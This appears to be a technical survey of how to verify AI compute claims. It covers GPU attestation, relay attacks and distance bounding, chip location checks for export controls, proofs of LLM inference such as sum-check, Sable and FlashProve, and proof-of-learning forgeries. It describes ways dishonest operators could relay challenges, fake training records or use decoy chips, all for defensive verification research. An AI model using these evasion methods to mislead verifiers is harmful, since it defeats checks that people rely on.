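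Inspectors could depend less on the maker by recording each chip's public key when the prover installs it. Birkholz and colleagues describe this kind of direct trust, in which the verifier trusts particular devices instead of everything the manufacturer vouches for. The maker could then no longer invent extra chips or make an honest prover fail by revoking its certificates. But if someone had copied a chip's secret key in the factory, the copy would still work, and inspectors who ignored revocations could miss a warning that a key had been stolen.

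The two sides could also run the same job on chips from different makers or under different operators and compare the results. The Ritual developer points out that one honest operator is enough to expose a wrong answer. But matching answers can't rule out a second, undeclared job on the same chips.

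## Stopping the prover from passing the challenge to another machine

In a relay attack, the machine that receives the challenge passes it to a second machine and returns that machine's answer. For example, a genuine H100 in another building can sign a report on behalf of the machine the verifier wants to test. The answer is correct and fresh because a real device computed it after the verifier chose the nonce, but the verifier learns nothing about the machine it meant to test.

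In a traditional illustration of a relay attack, a woman who can't play chess plays two grandmasters by post. She copies each one's moves to the other, so she either wins one game or draws both. In 1987, Desmedt, Bengio and Goutier suggested using the same trick against an identification protocol, according to *Distance-bounding facing both mafia and distance frauds* (2014). *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) describes how relays also work against contactless payment cards and wireless car keys. Cryptography alone doesn't prevent relay attacks, because the machine in the middle can pass messages on without reading or changing them.

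### Puzzles, checksums and signed reports

A computing puzzle is not tied to a particular device, so any fast enough machine can solve it. Monfared and colleagues tie their memory test to a GPU model, but another GPU of that model can still answer it. The answer is a short hash, which takes almost no time to forward.

Timed checksums have the same weakness. Ivanov and colleagues run theirs on the fastest GPU in the machine, so that a prover can't gain speed by using a different one. But an untampered GPU of the same model could compute the checksum for a tampered one in the normal time. The time limit for their basic loop leaves about 2.3 milliseconds to spare, and passing a short message between GPUs in one server takes microseconds. To prevent this, the verifier would have to test all the server's GPUs at the same time, so that each was busy with its own checksum.

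Researchers call the relay a cuckoo attack when it involves signed reports. *simTPM* (2019) describes malware that forwards a verifier's messages from an infected computer to a genuine security chip in a computer the attacker controls. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes a version in which an attacker presents a genuine report from its own machine together with a reputable organisation's certificates. Intel's ownership statements can expose this version.

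*PRA-TLS* (2026) proposes a way to detect relays between CPUs. The program that the customer contacts and the service that produces the report both run in protected memory, and each derives a key from a secret specific to its machine. The service encrypts a nonce with its key. The program can decrypt it only if both are on the same machine, because a service on another machine would have a different key. This protects a customer against a dishonest host, but a prover who had extracted the CPU's secret could imitate either side.

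### Limiting the distance

The verifier can also limit how far away the responding machine is. If an answer arrives after time *t* and computing it takes at least *h*, the distance to the responder is at most

*d* = *v* × (*t* − *h*)/2,

where *v* is the signal's speed. In optical fibre, *v* is about 200 kilometres per millisecond, hence the limit of 100 kilometres for a 1-millisecond round trip.

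A quick answer can show that a chip is near Singapore, because the prover can't remove delay. The prover can add delay, though, so a slow answer doesn't show that the chip is outside China. Alpay and Alpay point out that enforcement needs honest measuring points near the permitted sites. The verifier should also count a slow answer as a failure, since otherwise a prover could hide a chip's location by adding delay.

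The verifier has to set its deadline using the fastest connection the prover could have, rather than ordinary internet speeds. Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route, so two cities 1,000 kilometres apart might normally have a round trip of 20 milliseconds. If the verifier sets its deadline at 20 milliseconds, a prover with its own direct fibre could be 2,000 kilometres away. Microwave links through air are faster than fibre, at almost 300 kilometres per millisecond, which raises the limit for a 1-millisecond round trip from 100 kilometres over fibre to 150.

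Uncertainty about *h* can matter much more. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes timing a GPU while it computes its own fingerprint, which takes about 2.9 seconds. A prover that made this program 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to move the GPU 2,900 kilometres. Random variation in the running time causes the same problem. A location test therefore works best if the timed part includes almost no computation.

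### Making the prover move a lot of data

Relaying a challenge is fast because it involves little data. Moving 60 gigabytes over a 400-gigabit link takes at least 1.2 seconds, while forwarding a 32-byte answer takes only a network round trip. A memory test therefore catches a prover that has to fetch the data, but not one that sends the challenge to a second GPU with its own copy. The prover could have made that copy at any time since the verifier first supplied the data.

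Filling all the declared GPUs with different data leaves no room for such a copy, but doesn't stop an undeclared GPU from helping. The verifier could instead demand a large, incompressible answer. Suppose the verifier's cable to the machine carries 400 gigabits a second, but the prover's other connections carry only 1 gigabit a second. A 10-gigabyte answer takes 0.2 seconds to arrive from the machine itself and at least 80 seconds from anywhere else. Without a limit on the prover's connections, a large answer gives little protection, because a relay can pass on each part as it arrives.

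### Distance bounding

Brands and Chaum introduced the first distance-bounding protocol in 1993. It keeps slow cryptography out of the timed part:

1. The device chooses *n* random secret bits and sends a commitment to them.
2. The verifier sends one random bit and starts a clock.
3. The device immediately XORs this bit with its next secret bit and returns the result.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the device has used all its secret bits.
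5. The device reveals the secret bits and signs a record of the whole exchange.
6. The verifier checks the commitment, the signature and the time of every round.

A relay close to the verifier can't wait for a distant device to answer, so it has to guess each reply. It could send the device a guessed challenge in advance, but the guess would be wrong half the time, and the signed record would show the error. To appear closer, a distant device would have to send each reply before the challenge arrives, and the commitment prevents it from changing its secret bits afterwards.

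Either way, the chance of passing all *n* rounds is (1/2)^*n*, which *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015) describes as the best possible. With twenty rounds, the chance is below one in a million.

Hancke and Kuhn later designed a simpler version for devices that share a secret key with the verifier. Both sides use the key and fresh nonces to compute two strings of bits, and each challenge selects which string the device answers from. The device doesn't need to sign anything, but a relay that queries it in advance can learn one of the two possible answers for each round. The relay then passes each round with probability 3/4, so the verifier needs about 48 rounds for the same protection.

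*Security Analysis of two Distance-Bounding Protocols* (2011) defines three attacks that involve distance. They have close equivalents for GPUs:

| Attack | Original meaning | Equivalent for a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Distance fraud | A dishonest device pretends to be closer than it is | A distant GPU sends its answers early |
| Mafia fraud | An attacker relays messages to an honest device far away | The prover forwards the challenge to an unmodified chip elsewhere |
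| Terrorist fraud | A dishonest distant device helps an attacker near the verifier, without helping it in future attacks | A distant GPU gives a nearby machine the secret bits for the timed rounds, then signs the record |

Brands and Chaum left terrorist fraud as an open problem. Some later protocols deter it by design, so that sharing the secret bits also reveals the device's long-term key. This might stop an employee from lending someone a door pass, but it wouldn't deter a prover who owns both machines and is willing to copy the key. For GPUs, the chip itself would have to carry out the timed rounds and keep the secret bits from its owner.

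Current GPUs don't have a circuit for distance bounding. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020) explains that distance bounding over short ranges needs special radios and precise clocks, securely wired to the chip that holds the key. Such protocols tolerate timing errors of only a few nanoseconds, because each nanosecond changes the measured distance by about 15 centimetres. Security chips' signing times vary by far more than that. However, a verifier checking which country a chip is in can tolerate errors of a millisecond or more, so an ordinary signed reply over the internet may be enough.

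### Locating a rented GPU

Alpay and Alpay tested whether a customer could check a GPU's location using public measuring points. Each measurement gives a circle around a known place, with a radius calculated from the shortest round-trip time. The GPU's host should be where all the circles overlap, so the customer can reject any claimed site outside that area.

In Alpay and Alpay's first test, a machine that was supposedly in Sofia measured its delay to 30 known points. The smallest circle calculated from these delays had a radius of 3,168 kilometres. The test rejected distant cities such as Tokyo and New York but accepted Reykjavik, about 3,700 kilometres from Sofia. Alpay and Alpay report rejecting 9 of 11 false sites, but their table lists only ten, and the test rejected nine of those. They ruled out Reykjavik because the machine's internet connection belonged to a Bulgarian company, but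 a relay in Sofia would have produced the same evidence.

For a B200, they measured in the other direction, using RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices that volunteers host. The machine didn't answer ordinary pings, so the devices timed connections to one of its open ports. Of the 169 devices that got a reply, one reported a round trip far too short for its registered location, and Alpay and Alpay discarded it. They report that measurements from the other 168 placed the machine within 44 kilometres of its claimed site and ruled out all 11 false sites.

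The nearest device had a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which by itself gives a limit of 79 kilometres. Alpay and Alpay don't show how they got from 79 to 44 kilometres, so 79 kilometres from that device is the safer figure. With a V100, the nearest device was farther away, and the corresponding limit was 298 kilometres.

The faulty device was easy to spot because its result conflicted with all the others. A prover could avoid such a conflict by putting its own measuring device beside the GPU and registering that device at a false site. It could then delay its replies to the honest devices until their circles included that site. Verifiers that expect cheating therefore need to run their own measuring devices.

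An even more serious problem is that the B200 test located whatever machine answered on the open port. The provider could put a cheap server in the claimed data centre and have it forward the customer's work to a GPU elsewhere. Alpay and Alpay argue that the GPU's fingerprint rules this out because another chip wouldn't reproduce it, but the timed replies didn't contain the fingerprint. Their certificate links the fingerprint to the timings with a hash, which can't show that both came from the same place. A stronger test would time an answer that only the right GPU could produce.

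### Machines in the same building

Two servers 100 metres apart differ by only a microsecond in round-trip time, far less than the normal variation in internet delay. Cankaya uses the term "response-time domain" for a group of locations that a particular verifier can't tell apart by timing. If a verifier's measurements vary by a millisecond, everything within about 100 kilometres may belong to one domain. A device on the data centre's own network can distinguish much smaller domains.

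Cankaya estimates that a server can read its own main memory in 70 to 200 nanoseconds. Reading another server's memory over a fast network takes 1 to 2 microseconds, even with remote direct memory access (RDMA), which bypasses the other server's processor. With carefully tuned software, the network card's timing might vary by tens to a few hundred nanoseconds. The difference between local and remote read times would then be around ten times this variation.

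These figures come from measuring the components separately. Cankaya wrote in his 2026 draft that, to his knowledge, nobody had yet used a timed challenge over a network to tell one server's memory from another's.

If the answer takes half a second to compute, ordinary variation in the computing time will hide a relay delay of a microsecond, so the verifier should ask for a single stored block, as in the later proofs of secure erasure. It can also ask many questions in turn, sending each only after the previous answer arrives. A relay that adds 1.5 microseconds to each of 1,000 questions adds 1.5 milliseconds in total. The delay doesn't accumulate when the verifier asks for one long calculation, because the relay forwards the question only once.

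### Disconnection and nearby probes

The most direct defence is to disconnect the machine from everything except the verifier. This is inconvenient for AI workloads, because large models run on many connected GPUs. Inspectors could instead isolate a whole group of servers and challenge all of them at once. Passing a challenge to another machine in the group would then help the prover little, provided the challenges kept every GPU busy or filled its memory.

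Unplugging the network cables may not be enough, since a hidden radio or a signal over the power lines could carry a short answer. Cankaya thinks keeping such channels below a few kilobits a second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At 1 kilobit a second, a 32-byte answer takes about a quarter of a second to send, so the prover could still relay a challenge that has a long deadline. A one-megabyte answer would take more than two hours. Short deadlines and large answers are therefore still useful after the cables are unplugged.

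If the machine has to stay connected, the verifier can place a small timing device, or probe, beside it. Cankaya lists several earlier designs that did this, including two that used a SIM card inside the device being tested. A SIM card's connection is slow, but its delay is very steady. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* mentions a proposal for a trusted USB device that detects relays on behalf of a distant verifier. This approach depends on guards, seals or inspections to stop the prover from moving the probe to another machine.

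A probe for every server would be expensive. Cankaya suggests one for each group of GPUs connected by NVLink, and expects this to cost far less than the GPUs. Such a probe might show that an answer came from the right group, but not necessarily which GPU produced it.

### Location checks in products and law

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and smugglers move chips from permitted countries to China. A location check to detect this smuggling doesn't have to distinguish neighbouring servers. Singapore is about 2,600 kilometres from Guangzhou, so a relay between them adds at least 26 milliseconds over fibre. The check can still fail near borders, since a 1-millisecond reply to a measuring point in Singapore can't rule out that the chip is in Johor Bahru, a Malaysian city just across a narrow strait.

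*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a basic version of the method already works on H100s. The chip sends a signed reply to a server at a known location, and the server times the reply. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing software that uses delays to its own servers to estimate a chip's location. The software is optional for customers and will reportedly appear first on the Blackwell generation. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5–12.5 million a year to run a network of servers.

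The method works only once a chip is installed and connected to a network, so it can't detect diversion during shipping. It also relies on the chip's key staying secret. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* warns that a smuggler could extract the key, leave a decoy at the approved site to sign the replies, and take the real chip elsewhere.

Decoys are already a problem for physical inspections. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly shipped servers to China and then deceived inspectors with non-working replicas that had copied labels and serial numbers. Requiring a signed, timed reply would have exposed the replicas. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to deliver randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. A relay can't help an owner who has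 to deliver the chip itself, although inspectors would still have to recognise a counterfeit.

The US Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. That month, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's account and adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment.

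The Chip Security Act might not lead to timed checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's version, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism". Timed signals would count, but so would periodic on-site audits. Rehman objects that the text doesn't require inspections to be random, so owners might have time to prepare for them.

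By 8 December 2026, the House's annual defence bill included the act. Congress was on track to pass the new export controls within days, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

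## Checking that a particular workload was run

This section covers claims about the prover's real job, such as answering a prompt or training a model. The challenges described so far are artificial tasks that the verifier invents. Timing can show that a chip is near Singapore, and a signed report can show that it is an H100, but neither shows that an answer came from the language model the customer paid for.

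For a prompt, the claim has the form

*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *s*),

where *F* is the agreed program, *W* is the model's weights, *x* is the prompt, *s* is the seed for any random choices, and *y* is the reply. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, lists what a customer who sees only *y* can't rule out. The provider might have used a different model, compressed the weights more than it advertised, cut the answer short or picked words with other random numbers. The prover therefore publishes a commitment to *W* in advance. The verifier supplies *s*, because a prover that chose its own seed could keep trying seeds until it got the reply it wanted.

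The verifier can then demand a mathematical proof, rerun a sample of the work, or have two parties do the same job and settle any disagreement.

### Sum-check on four numbers

Most proofs for large models use the sum-check protocol, which dates from the early 1990s. It lets a verifier check that a long sum is right without adding it up.

Take the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7, which add up to 17. Label them with two bits, so that *g*(0,0) = 3, *g*(0,1) = 5, *g*(1,0) = 2 and *g*(1,1) = 7. One simple polynomial gives all four values:

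*g*(*a*, *b*) = 3 − *a* + 2*b* + 3*ab*.

It also has values at points such as (10, 4), which the protocol uses:

1. The prover claims that the sum is 17. It adds *g*(*a*, 0) and *g*(*a*, 1) and sends the result, 8 + *a*.
2. The verifier puts in *a* = 0 and *a* = 1, gets 8 and 9, and checks that they add up to 17. It then picks a random value for *a*, say 10, which gives 18.
3. The prover must now show that *g*(10, 0) + *g*(10, 1) = 18. It sends *g*(10, *b*) = 32*b* − 7.
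4. The verifier puts in *b* = 0 and *b* = 1, gets −7 and 25, and checks that they add up to 18. It picks a random value for *b*, say 4, which gives 121.
5. The verifier calculates *g*(10, 4) itself, gets 121 and accepts.

Suppose the prover had claimed a sum of 18. The honest expression 8 + *a* would fail the check in step 2, so the prover would have to send something else, such as 8 + 2*a*. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so unless the verifier happens to pick that point, the prover is left with a new false claim, here that the next sum is 28 instead of 18. This repeats in every round until the verifier calculates the true value in the last step and finds the mismatch.

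Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime *p*. A sum of 2^*n* numbers takes *n* rounds, so a billion numbers take 30 rounds. If the polynomial has degree at most *d* in each variable, a false sum passes with probability at most *nd*/*p*.

### From sums to a language model

Each entry in a matrix product is a sum, so the same protocol can check the operation that dominates AI workloads. Let *A*, *B* and *C* stand for the polynomials that pass through the entries of three matrices. If *C* is the product of the other two, then

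*C*(*u*, *v*) = Σ *A*(*u*, *k*) × *B*(*k*, *v*)

for any *u* and *v*, where *k* runs over the columns of *A*. The verifier picks *u* and *v* at random, and sum-check reduces the claim about *C*(*u*, *v*) to one value of *A* and one value of *B*. For matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, this takes 15 rounds. Freivalds' check needs the whole of *C*, but here the verifier sees only a few numbers.

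In a neural network, *B* usually contains weights and *A* is the previous layer's output. The prover uses its commitment to the weights to prove the value of *B*, and the value of *A* becomes the claim to check for the previous layer. The proof works backwards until it reaches the prompt, which the verifier knows. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum developed this layer-by-layer method for general computations made of additions and multiplications.

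Some steps in a language model, such as exponentials, are awkward to write as additions and multiplications. For these, the prover uses a table of correct input-output pairs and proves that every pair it used is in the table. Suppose it used the pairs *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, each encoded as a number, and used table entry *t*ⱼ a total of *m*ⱼ times. A method called LogUp checks at a random point *z* that

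Σ 1/(*z* − *a*ᵢ) = Σ *m*ⱼ/(*z* − *t*ⱼ).

A pair that isn't in the table normally adds a term on the left that nothing on the right can match. But in arithmetic modulo *p*, a false pair used exactly *p* times adds *p*/(*z* − *a*), which equals zero, so the check misses it. Solberg's prime is about 2.1 billion, and a text of 16,384 tokens (words or parts of words) needs about 700 billion lookups. Sable therefore splits the lookups into groups of about a billion and checks each group separately.

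Sum-check is interactive because the verifier sends a random number in each round. The prover can remove the interaction by calculating each random number from a hash of everything it has sent so far. The result is a file that anyone can check at any time. But the prover can then make many attempts in private, so a prime of 2.1 billion is too small, because a false matrix product could pass about once in 70 million attempts. Solberg draws the random values from a number system with about 2¹²⁴ elements, and puts the error for the whole proof at 2⁻¹⁰³.

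A proof is succinct if it is much smaller than the computation and much quicker to check than the computation is to run. It is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. A company can then prove that a reply came from a secret model without revealing the model's weights.

### Changing the model to make it provable

These proofs need exact arithmetic, but language models normally use floating-point numbers, which round after each step. Solberg replaced the whole model with an integer version in which the inputs determine every rounding and every choice of word. All intermediate values also have to stay below the prime *p*, because otherwise a wrong value that differs from the right one by a multiple of *p* would look the same.

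The provider has to serve this integer version to its customers, because the proof doesn't apply to the original. For Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. The integer version's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. Integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general-knowledge test and a mathematics test, so the loss may be acceptable in practice.

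### What proofs cost

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply at this rate would take 18 days, assuming a separate proof for each new token. A prover can instead prove the whole reply at once after it is finished, as in *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026). That system proved 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, both very small models, and checking took 1 to 3.7 seconds.

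Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Solberg's Sable took 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove a 4,096-token text for Qwen2.5-32B. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. FlashProve processed about 110 tokens a second on one H100 (Pogorelec, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens (Constantin, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, 2026).

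| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time per token | Proof size | Zero-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | A100 | 0.39 s | Under 0.2 MB for 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | Server CPU | 0.70 s | – | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | 0.023 s | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 17 billion active | H100 | 0.009 s | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | Yes |

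The speeds for Sable and FlashProve aren't directly comparable, because the proofs cover different things. A Sable proof covers every token in the reply, the random choices, and the point where the reply stops. Solberg points out that by default, a FlashProve proof certifies only the single most likely token to follow a given text. An optional setting covers every token in a stored reply but applies a looser test. FlashProve also doesn't check random choices, and it would accept a reply the provider had cut short.

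Sable's main weakness is that it isn't zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak them. The system therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

Producing a proof still takes far more computation than producing the reply. Sable's proofs took 41 to 50 times as long to produce as running the integer model. FlashProve used 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary software running the same model. A provider could reduce the extra computation by committing to all its replies and proving only the ones the verifier picks at random. If each proof takes 72 times the normal GPU time, proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7% to the provider's GPU time.

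The checking program could also contain mistakes. Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's main security properties in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code describe exactly the same system. A second checking program, written in Lean, gave the same result as the fast checking program on every test proof.

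Proofs of training are much further from practical use. Xia and colleagues cite a system that takes two to four minutes to prove one step of fine-tuning for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. This kind of fine-tuning changes only a small add-on to the model, yet proving one step for a 7-billion-parameter model required 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The work fitted on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handled one layer at a time.

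*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chooses. It doesn't prove each training step, so the length of the training run doesn't matter. The researchers estimated a proving time of 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model by timing individual operations on synthetic data and adding up the results, but they didn't time a complete proof. The method also doesn't show how the prover trained the model, so a stolen model would pass too.

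### Re-executing a sample

A verifier with access to the weights can repeat some of the work. Re-execution takes about as much computation as the original job, instead of 40 to 90 times as much. Checking a finished reply can be faster than generating it, because a model can process all the tokens of a known text in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues cite a speed-up of three to five times.

The prover commits to a complete record of its work before it learns which parts the verifier will check. The verifier then picks some parts at random, gets their data, compares it with the commitment and reruns the computation. For a training run, the record includes checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved along the way.

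Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed a scheme of this kind for showing who had trained a model. The trainer saves the weights every *k* steps and records which training examples it used in each step. To check one interval, the verifier loads the weights *W*ₜ, performs the next *k* steps and gets its own version of the weights, *W*′. It accepts the interval if

distance(*W*′, *W*ₜ₊ₖ) < δ.

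The tolerance δ is necessary because repeating the same training on GPUs doesn't give exactly the same weights. To save work, Jia and colleagues suggested checking only the largest changes in each pass through the training data, since someone who faked a record would probably have to make a large jump to the final weights at some point. They argued that constructing a false record backwards from a finished model would take at least as much computation as training it.

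Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), including several of the scheme's inventors, showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that this argument fails. One earlier forgery used false checkpoints so close together that every change between them was smaller than the verifier's tolerance. Fang and colleagues stopped that forgery by making both the checked intervals and the tolerance ten times smaller.

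The rule of checking the largest changes was a more serious weakness, because a forger who knows it can influence which intervals the verifier checks and make sure those are genuine. Fang and colleagues produced forgeries that worked across different settings and took far less computation than the earlier ones. They concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how training works, but considered commitments a promising defence.

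If the trainer has to publish a hash of each checkpoint during training, a thief who obtains only the finished model can't publish the earlier hashes afterwards. If the verifier then picks intervals to re-execute at random, a forger also can't influence which ones are checked. However, a dishonest trainer who plans ahead can still publish hashes of false checkpoints on time, and the verifier has to catch those by re-execution.

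Randomly checking a long training run also takes a lot of computation. A run of a million steps with a checkpoint every 100 steps has 10,000 intervals. Checking 300 of them, usually enough to catch a prover who falsified 1%, means repeating 3% of the run's computation. If only one interval is false, the same checks miss it 97% of the time. A prover might need only one false interval to insert weights from an undeclared training run. The resulting change in weights would probably be large, so it makes sense to check the largest changes between checkpoints as well as a random sample.

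### Settling a dispute by halving

A referee can find a single false step much more efficiently if two parties have run the same job and at least one of them is honest. Suppose both performed a million training steps from the same starting point and kept a hash of the model's state after each step, but ended with different results. The referee asks both for the hash after step 500,000. If the hashes match, the parties diverged later, so the referee next asks about step 750,000. If they differ, it asks about step 250,000.

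Each question halves the range, and 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, so 20 rounds are enough to find a step where both parties agree on the state before it but disagree on the state after it. The referee re-executes only that step to learn who was wrong.

Even one step can be a lot of work for a large model, whose checkpoint may take up many gigabytes. *Verde* (2025) therefore applies the same idea within the step. It treats the step as a network of basic operations, including those that compute the weight updates, and finds the first operation on which the parties disagree. The referee then re-executes only that operation, which could be a single matrix-vector multiplication.

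The referee does very little work, but somebody has to run the whole job a second time. This could suit a marketplace where a customer hires two suppliers who don't know each other. A state checking a rival's training run would need as many GPUs as the rival used and access to the training data. If the two parties running the job collude, they give the same false answer and no dispute arises.

Halving also works only if honest parties get identical results. Otherwise, the referee would find a harmless rounding difference and might blame an honest supplier for it.

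### Why honest GPUs disagree

Rounding makes the sum of several numbers depend on the order in which they are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101.

Differences like this can change the text a language model produces. If two possible next tokens have almost the same score, a tiny error can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different token. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters answered the same prompt 1,000 times. It gave 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the most likely next token and added no deliberate randomness.

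Cankaya found that the order of additions usually changes for reasons the prover could record. A server groups requests into batches, and the software uses different routines for different batch sizes. These routines add the same numbers in different orders. Most of the language models Cankaya tested gave identical results every time when he kept the same GPU model, software, batch size and division of work between GPUs.

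The exceptions used atomic additions, instructions that let many threads add their results to the same total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya traced the problem to routines that some compressed models use to unpack their weights. Switching to a different routine for the same model fixed the problem. He didn't test training, where atomic additions are more common, although there are routines that avoid them.

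### Controlled rounding

One solution is to make different GPUs round to the same value, using a method from Srivastava, Arora and Boneh's *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). The trainer calculates with more digits than it needs and rounds the intermediate results to fewer, which usually removes small errors in the extra digits.

Rounding alone doesn't always work, because two nearly equal values can fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, 2.4999 rounds to 2 and 2.5001 rounds to 3. The trainer records which way it rounded values that were close to a boundary, and the auditor rounds the same way. The auditor should follow the record only if its own value is also close to that boundary. Otherwise a dishonest trainer could use the record to change the results.

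Srivastava and colleagues trained an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million on three types of Nvidia GPU. The final weights were identical on all three, so two parties could use this method with dispute by halving. But the models were thousands of times smaller than today's largest, and the GPUs were older. The method is also slow on AI chips because it calculates with extra digits, and the chips are designed to work quickly with few.

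Fixing the order of the additions may be enough to make results repeatable when a model is answering prompts. Cankaya cites one set of routines that gave the same results for every batch size but processed about 20% fewer tokens per second. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has since reported very little slowdown from its own version. These routines don't by themselves make different GPU models produce the same results.

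### Allowing for small differences

Karvonen and colleagues accept that honest results differ and measure whether the differences are larger than they should be. Most software picks the next token by giving each possible token a score, adding random noise to each score and choosing the highest total. Their main method, Token-DiFR, relies on this process. If the prover and verifier use the same seed, they add the same noise, so they should nearly always pick the same token. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched.

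When the tokens differ, the verifier looks at how close the decision was. Suppose its own first choice had a total of 5.2 and the prover's token had 5.1. Rounding could easily explain that gap of 0.1, but a gap of 3 would be suspicious. The verifier limits the effect of extreme gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with results from honest machines. If both sides use the same seed, the prover only has to send the reply.

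Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and collected about a million tokens for each of nine setups per model. The setups included honest runs on different GPUs and runs with four kinds of deviation. With 300 tokens, Token-DiFR distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from the original almost perfectly. It usually needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a milder compression of the model's working memory.

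The method was less reliable when the verifier had to accept several types of GPU as honest. For the 30-billion-parameter model, it then couldn't reliably detect a small increase in randomness or a bug that affected 1% of tokens. One popular software package differed from the others about as much as the compressed working memory did. Karvonen and colleagues left that package out of the main honest group, which shows that someone has to decide which differences are acceptable.

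A second method, Activation-DiFR, needs much less text. The prover multiplies the model's internal values by a random matrix to get a short summary, which it sends to the verifier. The verifier calculates its own summary and measures the distance between the two. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression almost perfectly. But the summaries don't show that the model chose the words, because a prover could write any text it liked, run the right model on it and send the correct summaries.

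A tolerance always leaves a dishonest prover some freedom. Cankaya points out that the prover could send hidden messages through harmless-looking choices between nearly equal tokens. This hardly matters to a customer checking whether a provider is using a cheaper model, but it matters much more in an agreement between states, where a prover might try to smuggle out information or disguise changes to its software.

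### Reproducing every bit

A verifier that uses bit-exact emulation doesn't have to allow for rounding differences, because its software imitates every rounding decision that the prover's GPU makes. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) covers the matrix units of the V100, A100, H100 and B200, which don't follow the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic. The researchers refined their software until it matched each chip on about 10 million random inputs.

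Emulating a language model takes more than emulating a matrix unit, and Badash and colleagues left it for future work. Cankaya also had to reproduce the order in which Nvidia's software combines blocks of a matrix, and the slightly inaccurate results that GPUs give for functions such as exponentials. For one of these functions, he recorded the GPU's output for every possible 32-bit input in a 4-gigabyte table.

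He tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. In the part of the model that relates words to one another, all 71 million intermediate values for a 4,000-token text matched the GPU's exactly. He also checked one pass through all 36 layers.

To make such a check possible, the prover has to record the GPU model, the exact weights, how it divided the work between GPUs, the software versions, and the size of each batch. The first four rarely change, and the batch size adds only one number for each pass through the model. The prover can commit to a hash of the values at the end of a long text instead of storing the intermediate values, because an earlier error would almost certainly change the final ones.

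Emulation is slow, but the verifier only needs it for a sample. Cankaya considers a model with 100 billion active parameters and a daily sample of 3,200 texts of 6,000 tokens each. Rerunning the sample takes 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, which three large server CPUs could perform in a day at normal speed. With emulation, it would take at least 30 CPUs. He calculates that if one record in a thousand is false, a verifier checking a sample of this size has a 96% chance of catching at least one.

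That probability assumes that the verifier picks the 3,200 texts independently, but Cankaya's sample consists of 50 batches of 64 texts. If a prover falsifies whole batches, the verifier has only 50 independent chances to catch it, and the probability falls to about 5%. The verifier can avoid this by picking one text from each of 3,200 batches. It wouldn't have to emulate the other texts in those batches, because in Cankaya's experiments a text's results depended on the number of other texts in its batch but not on their content.

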